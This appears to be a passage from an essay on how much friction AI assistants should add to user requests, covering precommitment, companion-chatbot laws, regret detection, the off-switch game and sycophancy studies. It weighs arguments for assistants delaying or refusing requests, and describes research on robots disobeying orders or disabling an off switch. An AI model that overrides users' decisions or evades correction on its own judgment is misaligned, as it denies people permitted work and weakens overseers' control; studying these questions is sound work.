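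Black and Helgason conclude that a counsellor may aim for an outcome if the counsellor is open about the aim and the method and the patient agrees. They aren't certain that consent would excuse manipulation, but they think promising neutrality and then steering the patient is worse. An assistant can meet their condition in two sentences: "I'd like to ask you about waiting, because you can't unsend this email. Or I can just send it."

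### When the user only wants the work done

The method suits people who are undecided. The programmer has made up their mind, so asking "What draws you to this fix?" would only waste their time. If the fix has a flaw, they need to know what it is. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* explains that "directive" counselling can mean either pushing people into a view or giving them information, help and structure. Withholding the second kind leaves people to work things out alone. An assistant that answers every request with a reflection would fail its users in this way.

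The assistant can reasonably draw out the user's reasons when the user has voiced both sides. If the employee says "send it, though I'll probably hate myself tomorrow", the assistant can reflect that doubt back. If the employee just says "send it", the assistant is justified in asking at most one open question, and only because the employee can't undo the action. Holding the email until the employee has answered a series of questions goes beyond asking first and becomes delay, which needs the stronger justification that soft paternalists demand.

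A counsellor would ask permission before giving advice, and the saver has already refused it by saying "no warnings, please". The assistant could still ask what the money is for. This question mentions no risk and leaves the saver to raise any worry, but the saver may reasonably hear it as a disguised warning. If the saver says "my retirement, I suppose", the assistant can reflect the hesitation back once. If the saver says "I've had ten years to think about it", there is no ambivalence to explore, and the assistant places the order.

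## Fifth position: let the user set the level in advance

Under the fifth position, the user says in advance when they would welcome resistance, so the assistant doesn't have to judge this during the request, as it does under the previous four. Someone who has regretted several late-night emails can tell the assistant, on a calm afternoon, to hold any email they write to their manager after ten at night. When the assistant later holds the resignation email, it is following that instruction rather than guessing what the user will want in the morning.

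Friction that someone has asked for isn't paternalistic, at least until they tell the assistant to stop. People also often know better than outsiders which temptations they give in to. Mill's point that people understand their own circumstances best therefore supports adding friction when they ask for it, as well as simply doing what they say.

### Binding oneself

Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's own later options. The standard example is Homer's Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. In the version told by the health humanities site Synapsis (2023), he orders his crew in advance to tie him to the mast, plug their ears and ignore everything he says until the ship has passed the island.

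In his essays on self-command in the 1980s, the American economist Thomas Schelling collected everyday examples of people limiting their own later choices. People let a friend hold their car keys before they start drinking, or order lunch before they are hungry. Schelling treated such a person almost as two people with different aims who take turns being in charge. He also pointed out that a promise to oneself is weak because the person who made it can release themselves at any time. An assistant could be the second party that such promises lack.

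Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a reason to honor a person's wish to be held back. It distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that craving not to determine what they do. Someone who says "stop me if I try to message my ex" expects a similar craving and has already decided they don't want to act on it.

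This doesn't show that the earlier wish should always prevail, because a second-order desire can change too. By Friday the user may want to write to the ex and be glad that they want to. Critics of Frankfurt, such as Gary Watson, also asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire.

### Advance directives in psychiatry

Psychiatry has a working model of precommitment in the self-binding directive, a document in which a person asks in advance for involuntary treatment. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, by Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, reviews the arguments about these documents. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that their episodes begin with fast speech, irritability and grand plans, and that by then they will refuse help. While well, they write down these signs and ask doctors to treat them even if they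 refuse.

Standing and Lawlor (2019) argue in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that people prone to "spiralling" deserve this way of protecting their autonomy, with safeguards. A research project described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* reviewed the arguments, interviewed mental health service users and others, and concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. Many countries, including Germany, still have no law on such directives.

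An assistant could copy the method: the user makes the rule while calm, describes the warning signs and says what should happen. The justification is weaker, though, because a manic episode often impairs judgement and can lead someone to lose their home, while a lonely person on a Friday evening is usually competent and risks much less. Some ethicists would enforce a directive even if the person is competent when they refuse it, because they think autonomy includes shaping one's life over time. That is a demanding argument to rely on when only a text message is at stake.

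### Concierge, collaborator and coach

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, apply the idea of chosen friction to the whole relationship between user and assistant. They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for the user's long-term well-being instead of for approval of the next reply. By well-being they mean outcomes over days, weeks or longer, including less regret, better relationships, more accurate beliefs and progress towards goals.

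Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, even though each reply would please them. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to judge whole series of conversations, for instance by asking volunteers later whether they regret what they did.

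In this design, the user picks one of three roles for the assistant. A *concierge* does the task, a *collaborator* thinks it through with the user, and a *coach* challenges the user when it matters. The programmer with the bug fix probably wants a concierge. The person who cut off their sister might choose a collaborator to go through the reasons on each side, or a coach to ask how the sister would describe the quarrel. If that person came back every night for the same verdict, the coach would point out the pattern.

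An assistant that pushes back must briefly say why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, without moralising. For example, it could say, "You told me you wanted to be speaking again by Christmas." The user can then overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. *Self++* (2026), a design for AI in virtual and augmented reality, includes a similar adviser that lets users edit their goals and decline a line of reasoning.

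Anderson and colleagues answer four objections:

- *Ordinary preference training is the right default, and a well-being mode would feel intrusive.* They would keep the default and add the mode for people who want it.
- *Long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure, and measuring them threatens privacy.* They agree that it is difficult and ask for minimal, voluntary data. They add that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.
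- *The mode would impose contested values.* They rely on users being able to choose the mode, see its reasons and leave it. They admit that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people, and want audits of these too.
- *A better interface would be enough.* They reply that a model trained to win approval would keep working against the interface.

The privacy worry deserves more weight than supporters of this position give it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that an assistant would probably need deep access to someone's digital and physical life to really understand their long-term goals.

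Anderson and colleagues' answer on values is also incomplete, because the measures they suggest can conflict. A novelist who chooses a miserable year in order to finish a book might score badly on the life satisfaction questionnaire but well on progress towards personal goals. They give no rule for such cases. Their paper is a proposal and offers no evidence yet that such a mode reduces regret.

### Monday's wish and Friday's wish

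Suppose a user says on Monday, "Stop me if I try to message my ex." At eleven on Friday night they dictate a message to the ex. The assistant reminds them of Monday's instruction, and they reply, "Ignore that."

If the *latest wish* prevails, the assistant sends the message. This rule is simple and never holds users to a choice they no longer want. But the user foresaw this moment on Monday, and under this rule the instruction they gave then serves only as a reminder.

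If the *earlier wish* prevails, the assistant refuses, as the user asked. But people don't always make such rules calmly or freely. The user may have made this one on Monday in a rage, or because a jealous new partner was in the room. Circumstances can also change, as when the ex's father dies on Thursday. An assistant that never gives way would hold a competent adult indefinitely to an instruction given one afternoon.

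As a compromise, the assistant can let the user make the rule stricter at once but delay any loosening by, say, a day. British gambling sites handle deposit limits this way, lowering them immediately and raising them only after a wait. The assistant doesn't have to decide which wish is authentic, because an urge may fade during the wait, while a real change of mind should last.

Suppose 100 users cancel such a rule on a Friday night, and 30 of them have really changed their minds. The other 70 would regret sending the message, and 50 of them would lose the urge within a day.

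| Rule | Regretted messages sent | The 30 who changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest wish | 70 | Send at once |
| Earlier wish | 0 | Cannot send through the assistant |
| One-day delay | 20 | Send a day late |

The delay works well here because a message to an ex can usually wait. It works poorly if the urge lasts for weeks or the matter is urgent. The user can also get around any of the rules by writing to the ex without the assistant.

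The assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by asking on Monday, "If you later tell me to ignore this, should I remind you, wait a day or refuse?" It can also ask about exceptions, such as messages about a child the two share. If it never asked, holding the message overnight is a fair reading of "stop me", but refusing forever to send it is not. A delay can fit the right to override that Anderson and colleagues insist on, provided the user chose the delay and can end the arrangement.

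The saver's "no warnings, please" can also be a precommitment, in this case against friction. If the saver chose that setting in January because they were tired of hearing the same cautions, it is a considered choice about how the assistant should treat them, and it should still count in June. If they add it in the excitement of placing the order, it deserves no more weight than the order does. Even then, the assistant shouldn't wait a day before following the instruction. The saver never asked for a delay, so imposing one would be soft paternalism and would need to be justified as such.

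### People who never choose

Many people will never open a settings page, so the default may matter more than the range of roles on offer. Anderson and colleagues would keep the usual compliant assistant as the default. That does little for the angry employee, who had no reason to plan for that night in advance. Making everyone choose at sign-up would help only a little, because new users would have to imagine situations they haven't yet faced.

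A better time to ask is after something has gone wrong. If the employee returns in the morning and writes, "I wish I hadn't sent that," the assistant can offer to hold late emails to managers in future. Until a user has chosen a level, the assistant should stay at the mild ones, commenting when the user seems to have missed something and asking before an action that can't be undone. It should delay or decline only if the user has given permission or one of the protective arguments justifies overriding them.

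The user has the strongest claim to set friction that exists for their own good. Operators also have legitimate reasons to add friction. For example, an employer might have its email assistant hold messages to clients for review. But operators have conflicts of interest, since a broker may earn more when customers trade and a companion app may earn more when users keep talking. A reasonable rule would let an operator add friction openly but not cancel friction that the user has requested. The developer could enforce that rule across every product built on its model. Legislators can go further and require companies to keep a minimum level of friction, which makes most sense for children and for products that profit from overuse.

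### Break reminders and other legal duties

Legislators have mostly added friction to companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. California's *SB 243*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to show a notice to any user they know is a minor at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The notice reminds the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must provide it "by default", which suggests that the user may be able to turn it off.

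A stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, will replace that duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its new obligations start on 1 July 2027. Its default settings include time limits that only a parent can change (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). The June draft set these at one hour per conversation and two hours a day (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

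The law may affect adults too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on whether a system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever the company built it for.

Twelve American states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine start in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often eleven of them require a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, which is not always a reminder to take a break:

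| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None required | Every three hours |

In October, New York added a law that will ban twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). China introduced its own rules in July. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes mandatory reminders after more than two hours of continuous use and pop-ups when a user shows signs of dependency. The rules exclude assistants for work, education and customer service.

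Many of these laws include crisis measures, but their other protections are mostly triggered by the user's age and the length of the session. A reminder every three hours would not help a user who dictates a resignation email in two minutes. Some of the protections may even interfere with friction that users choose for themselves. Adam's Law will turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, so a sixteen-year-old who says "stop me" on Monday may find on Friday that the chatbot has no record of it, unless a parent has turned memory on or the operator stores such requests separately.

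## Can an assistant tell when a wish is not a considered one?

Every position except the first requires the assistant to judge whether a user would stand by a request. A soft paternalist has to decide whether the employee is too angry to mean "send it", and an assistant that uses motivational interviewing has to notice doubts the employee may not have voiced. Rules that the user sets in advance only partly avoid the problem. The assistant can follow "Hold my emails to my manager after ten" by checking the time, but to follow "stop me if I'm about to do something rash" it has to recognise when the user is being rash.

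### What the assistant can and can't observe

The assistant has the wording of the request, the time, whatever history the product stores, and any conflict with goals the user mentioned earlier. Each of these clues has more than one explanation:

| Clue | What it may mean | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The email is full of insults | The employee is too angry to think ahead | The employee always writes like this |
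| It is midnight | The employee is tired or has been drinking | The employee works nights |
| The user has asked about the sister every evening this week | They doubt their decision | They are working out how to explain it to their parents |
| In March the saver wanted "nothing risky" | Excitement has displaced a settled goal | The saver has since inherited money |

Much of the evidence that would help is outside the conversation. The assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel with the sister. If it works from text, it can't hear whether the user is crying or laughing. It doesn't know whether a friend is urging the saver on. It also seldom learns what happened next, so it usually can't tell which of its guesses were wrong.

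### Why most flags are wrong when regret is rare

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if few people would regret what they ask for. Suppose that users would regret 50 of 1,000 requests, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 requests correctly and 95 wrongly.

| | Would regret it | Would stand by it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
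| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the detector's 135 flags, 40 are correct and 95 are false alarms, a success rate of only about 30%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%, higher than this one's 89.5%, while catching no unconsidered wishes.

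When a problem is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a detector flags. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. In 3,000 conversations, a detector with the same error rates would find 8 of the 10 severe cases and wrongly flag 299 others. Risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% in software development. The same angry wording is therefore stronger evidence of a problem in a message to a sister than in a complaint about a bug.

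A weak flag can still justify a mild response. Under the invented figures used earlier, asking a question was worthwhile above a 2% chance of regret and refusing above 20%. In the table, a flagged request has a 30% chance of regret and an unflagged one about 1%, so the detector helps the assistant decide whom to ask. But the case for refusing depends on how many people would regret the request, and nobody has measured that rate for midnight resignations. If it were 25 in 1,000 instead of 50, the chance after a flag would drop to 17%, which is too low to justify refusing.

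### When to leave the decision to the person

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is the better choice. In its model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce its plan and let the person switch it off.

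The robot's act could be holding the resignation email overnight. Suppose the assistant thinks a hold has a 60% chance of helping the employee, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance of harming them, which is worth −10. Holding the email without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant offers the hold instead, and the employee always judges correctly, they accept when it would help and refuse when it would harm, so the offer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

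Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Let *U* be the value of the act to the person. If the person is rational, the gain from deferring, compared with the robot's next best option, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is the good the robot would forgo by doing nothing, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 6 and 4, so deferring gains the smaller of the two, 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out to be either good or harmful.

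People make mistakes, though. If the employee chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the offer is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting unasked as long as *e* is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the person should decide if they err less often than the assistant's own best guess. An assistant that is 90% sure the hold would help should therefore defer only if the employee errs less than 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

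This calculation assumes that the employee is equally likely to err in either direction, but an angry employee probably isn't. If furious employees refuse every hold, including those that would help them, offering to hold the email is worth zero, and holding it without asking looks better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly study people who make mistakes in unimportant situations, whereas a rash resignation is a mistake about something important. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's best choice depends on five statistics, which an assistant would have to estimate for an employee it can't see.

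In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read someone's mailbox has other sources. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation in which the robot never learns the person's preferences, and instead treats the person's behaviour as a signal from which the robot can learn them. Only outcomes matter in all these models, so they don't address Feinberg's claim that the decision belongs to the employee even when the assistant would decide better.

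### When inferred preferences beat orders

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person responds. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the more familiar case in which a person gives orders and the robot chooses whether to follow them. Their robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the person values from their choices. It then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if this means disobeying the latest order.

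Suppose a programmer has chosen the more readable of two fixes nineteen times and then asks for the less readable one. An obedient assistant writes it, but an assistant that infers the programmer's preferences may conclude that the request was a mistake.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and strictly better unless the person never errs. The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because erratic orders are poor evidence of what someone values.

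The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The obscure fix, for instance, may be the only one that runs on an old server the assistant has never heard of. In simulations, robots that were missing such features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones. It is therefore safer for an assistant to consider too many possible motives than too few. For example, an assistant that weighs salaries and references but not self-respect will see most angry resignations as mistakes.

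Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to find such gaps. It obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether any set of values in its model could explain each one. If it often can't explain them, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. This is in tension with Feinberg's advice about the patient who wants a drug because it is harmful, which treats the strangeness of the request as evidence of disturbance. A strange request may mean that something is wrong with the person or that the assistant lacks a fact, and the assistant can often find out which by asking.

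The paper concludes that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are poor. Its proof applies better to the programmer than to the employee, because the robot learns from a long series of similar orders and most people resign too rarely to provide one.

### When behaviour misleads

The people in Milli and colleagues' model make random mistakes, which a robot can average out over many orders. People who regularly do things they don't want to do are harder to interpret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

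They model a person on a media platform as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one hooks it, and the thoughtful self decides the rest of the time. Let *v* be the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, *W* the value of spending that time elsewhere, *q* the chance after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more, and *p* the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. For someone who uses the platform at all,

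expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, two very different changes produce the same behaviour:

| | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile content | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Content that is harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |

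Sessions grow from five items to nine in both cases, so the platform can't tell from their length whether it has helped. If *p* rises above about 0.83, the thoughtful self expects a net loss from visiting and stays away, so the person quits just after their longest sessions.

Someone who sends an assistant forty messages about their sister could be in either of the last two rows. They may be working towards a decision or unable to stop going over the quarrel. An assistant that treats long conversations or frequent returns as signs of satisfaction could make things worse for someone who can't stop. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platforms need some information beyond engagement to tell the cases apart. Their model also assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones, which Sugden would dispute.

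### How well language models read people

Recent tests have had mixed results. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences by talking to a user, played by another language model, though their success varied greatly by task. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a person pursued goals that a robot had not been told about, and models had to name every goal without adding any. Their success also varied.

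A user's past choices help an assistant tell whether a wish is a considered one. *DRACULA* (2026) tested whether models could predict which actions people would want from an AI research tool. Knowing the same user's past choices improved the predictions a great deal, and helped more than rules the users had written to describe their ideal tool. But what someone chooses next isn't always what they would choose after reflection. If someone has sent ten angry emails and regretted them all, a model relying on their past choices would predict that they want to send another.

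Models may also take people too much at their word. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight language models predict each student's decision in 1,260 rounds of a game in which 42 students could promise to cooperate with an AI player and then decide whether to do so. In rounds where the student had stated a decision, reading the conversation hardly changed the models' accuracy, from 73% to 74%. But it raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when students kept their word and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

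The models' predictions were worst when students announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game. The models gave them a 69% chance of keeping to it, but they did so 40% of the time. Showing the models what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds lowered the prediction to 40%. Similarly, an assistant might put too much trust in "I've thought about this" unless it knows how such statements turned out before. The analogy is loose because the students had a reason to mislead their opponents, while users have less reason to mislead their assistant. The models were also fairly small and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones might do better.

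Strength of feeling is hard to judge from text. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, had 19 people use a companion built on Claude Opus 4.8 for two weeks, and compared its estimates of their emotions with their own ratings in 1,093 sessions. The correlation was 0.67 for how good or bad people felt, but only 0.24 for how stirred up they were. Eight participants said the companion had recognised the kind of feeling but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." An assistant deciding whether to hold an angry email needs to know how stirred up the user is, which is the measure the companion estimated worst.

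Users' approval wouldn't reveal such errors. The participants generally felt well understood, but how understood they felt in a session was almost unrelated to how accurate the estimates were. Some also adapted to the companion, including one who softened her wording so that the companion wouldn't exaggerate her feelings. People who learn that angry language triggers a delay may also soften their wording, and angry language would then no longer be a useful clue.

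More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which ten models were given the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and asked to predict their questionnaire answers. With the better of two search methods, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.38 for talking about mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. The correlations were close to zero or negative for matters that depend more on how a person experiences their life, such as support, belonging and disturbed sleep.

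The models often inferred from supportive messages that the recipient felt supported. Searching for more relevant messages improved predictions of most scores but worsened those for support. The problem seems to lie in the evidence as well as the models, because a message can show that a friend offered comfort but not whether it helped. Similarly, late-night messages show that someone was awake but are weak evidence of whether they were fit to decide.

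Assistants may handle acute danger better than ordinary regret. *K-Bench* (2026) found that current models can perform very well in high-risk mental health conversations when the risk emerges over a sustained exchange. It used simulated patients, whose conversations closely resembled those of real users. It gives a separate score for how well a model explores risk, because a conversation can sound caring without gathering the information needed for a safe reply. An assistant has much less chance to gather that information during a two-minute request to send an email.

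Some dangers depend on facts that a user never mentions. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge given only the question and answer scored the advice about 5 out of 7 for safety. When the judge was also given details showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation, the score fell to 3. Adding five facts about the user to the question improved the advice, but the judge still scored it about a point lower when given the user's full circumstances than when not. The researchers didn't check the judge's scores against those of human experts.

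In the study, the facts people said they would share largely matched those that professionals considered most important. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking the saver one question about their other money than by carefully analyzing their wording.

Over 95% of the ratings from Sharma and colleagues' classifier fell within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only in the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues' classifier also rated finished conversations, while an assistant has to decide before it replies.

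### What would settle the question

None of these tests asked people later whether they stood by what they had requested. A decisive study would have both the assistant and the user estimate, before the assistant replied, how likely the user was to regret the request. The assistant would then comply without adding friction, which could change the result. Days later, and again months later, researchers would give every participant the relevant facts and ask whether they still stood by the request. They would need to ask everyone because the people who complain are not a representative sample.

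The study would need to report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of request. It would also need to compare the assistant's errors with those of a simple rule, such as "ask before anything irreversible", and with the users' own. If the assistant predicted regret clearly better than users did, the case for protective friction would be much stronger. If users predicted it as well or better, the off-switch game would favour asking them and following their answer.

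Some people would still report less regret than they felt, because people tend to justify what they have already done. Researchers would also have to word the follow-up question in more than one way for requests like the one about the sister, where the answer may depend on the framing.

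## Does friction help people, and will they accept it?

Suppose a user writes "just tell me I was right to cut off my sister," and the assistant correctly infers that they have doubts. Challenging them might have no effect, or it might do harm by driving them to a chatbot that agrees with everybody. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly by comparing agreeable chatbots with critical ones or by making people do some work before they get an answer.

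### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

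The headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but reports differ on whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, the 49% is an average over two sets, advice requests and Reddit posts. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure for the advice requests as "48 percent more than humans did", which sounds like a relative increase. The paper's own charts point to a gap in percentage points, because they label each model with its difference from the human endorsement rate of 39%. On the Reddit posts the human rate was zero, so the 51% reported there can't be a relative increase. The models therefore endorsed users in about 87% of advice cases, not the 58% that a relative increase would give.

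Even the 87% figure needs careful interpretation, because it covers only replies that took a clear side. For the typical model, that was only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and two newer models in the November 2026 study of advice mostly declined to give a verdict on public policy.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma that someone had posted on Reddit, where readers had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with an approving or disapproving chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much approval raised or lowered the average rating on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval.

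| Rating | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

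The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. Neither change reliably affected how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. An assistant can therefore disagree in a friendly tone without weakening the effect, and a label saying "this is an AI" is unlikely to protect people from flattery.

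*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table therefore compares praise with condemnation, and can't show how much of the difference came from either one. The researchers had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. That tendency supports the critics of the most permissive position, who say that an assistant can't comply without exerting some influence.

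More apologies may also not always be better. Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. If the sister had been stealing from the user, a chatbot that persuaded the user to make amends would have done them a disservice.

PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments on political opinions by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025). People discussed a topic such as gun control with a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them, while a control group in the first two experiments talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Agreeing chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing chatbots made them less so. The third experiment compared chatbots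 that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts had the largest effect on people's views, while validation had the largest effect on how much they enjoyed the conversation. If that holds for personal decisions, an assistant could create friction through the facts it selects and still keep much of its warmth.

### People follow the advice they get

Flattery matters more if people act on it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about people's preference for agreeable AI, cites a survey of 1,019 South Koreans who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. That is about 80 people, or one in thirteen of everyone surveyed. The survey doesn't show how many of them were glad of the decision.

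Luettgau and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer in *People readily follow personal AI advice but it does not improve their well-being*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain either to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes or to chat with it about their hobbies. Of those who got advice, 75% later reported following it. But two to three weeks after the conversation, the people who got advice felt no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

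This trial tested advice, not friction, and average well-being is a crude measure of whether advice was good, since a good decision to resign can make someone miserable for a month. But the result weakens one defence of the agreeable assistant, that people are visibly better off for taking its advice. It also raises the stakes for friction, because people who act on an assistant's encouragement may act just as readily on its objections, including mistaken ones.

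### A chatbot that challenges its user

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, tested friction more directly. Lee reports that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that bothered them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that people who keep the default settings already get something close to a validating chatbot.

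Lee gives no effect sizes, and the longer replies are ambiguous. Hall and Hart treat them as a sign of mental effort, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. Practitioners of motivational interviewing warn that defending a choice strengthens a person's commitment to it, so longer replies could be a bad sign. Participants' feeling of having learned something is also weak evidence, because the experiment didn't check whether they later handled the relationship better.

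### Making people work before they get the answer

Some forms of friction contain no disagreement at all. They make the user think first, or hold back part of the answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential experiment that predates today's chatbots, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves before seeing it, wait for it, or ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these extra steps than with explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error.

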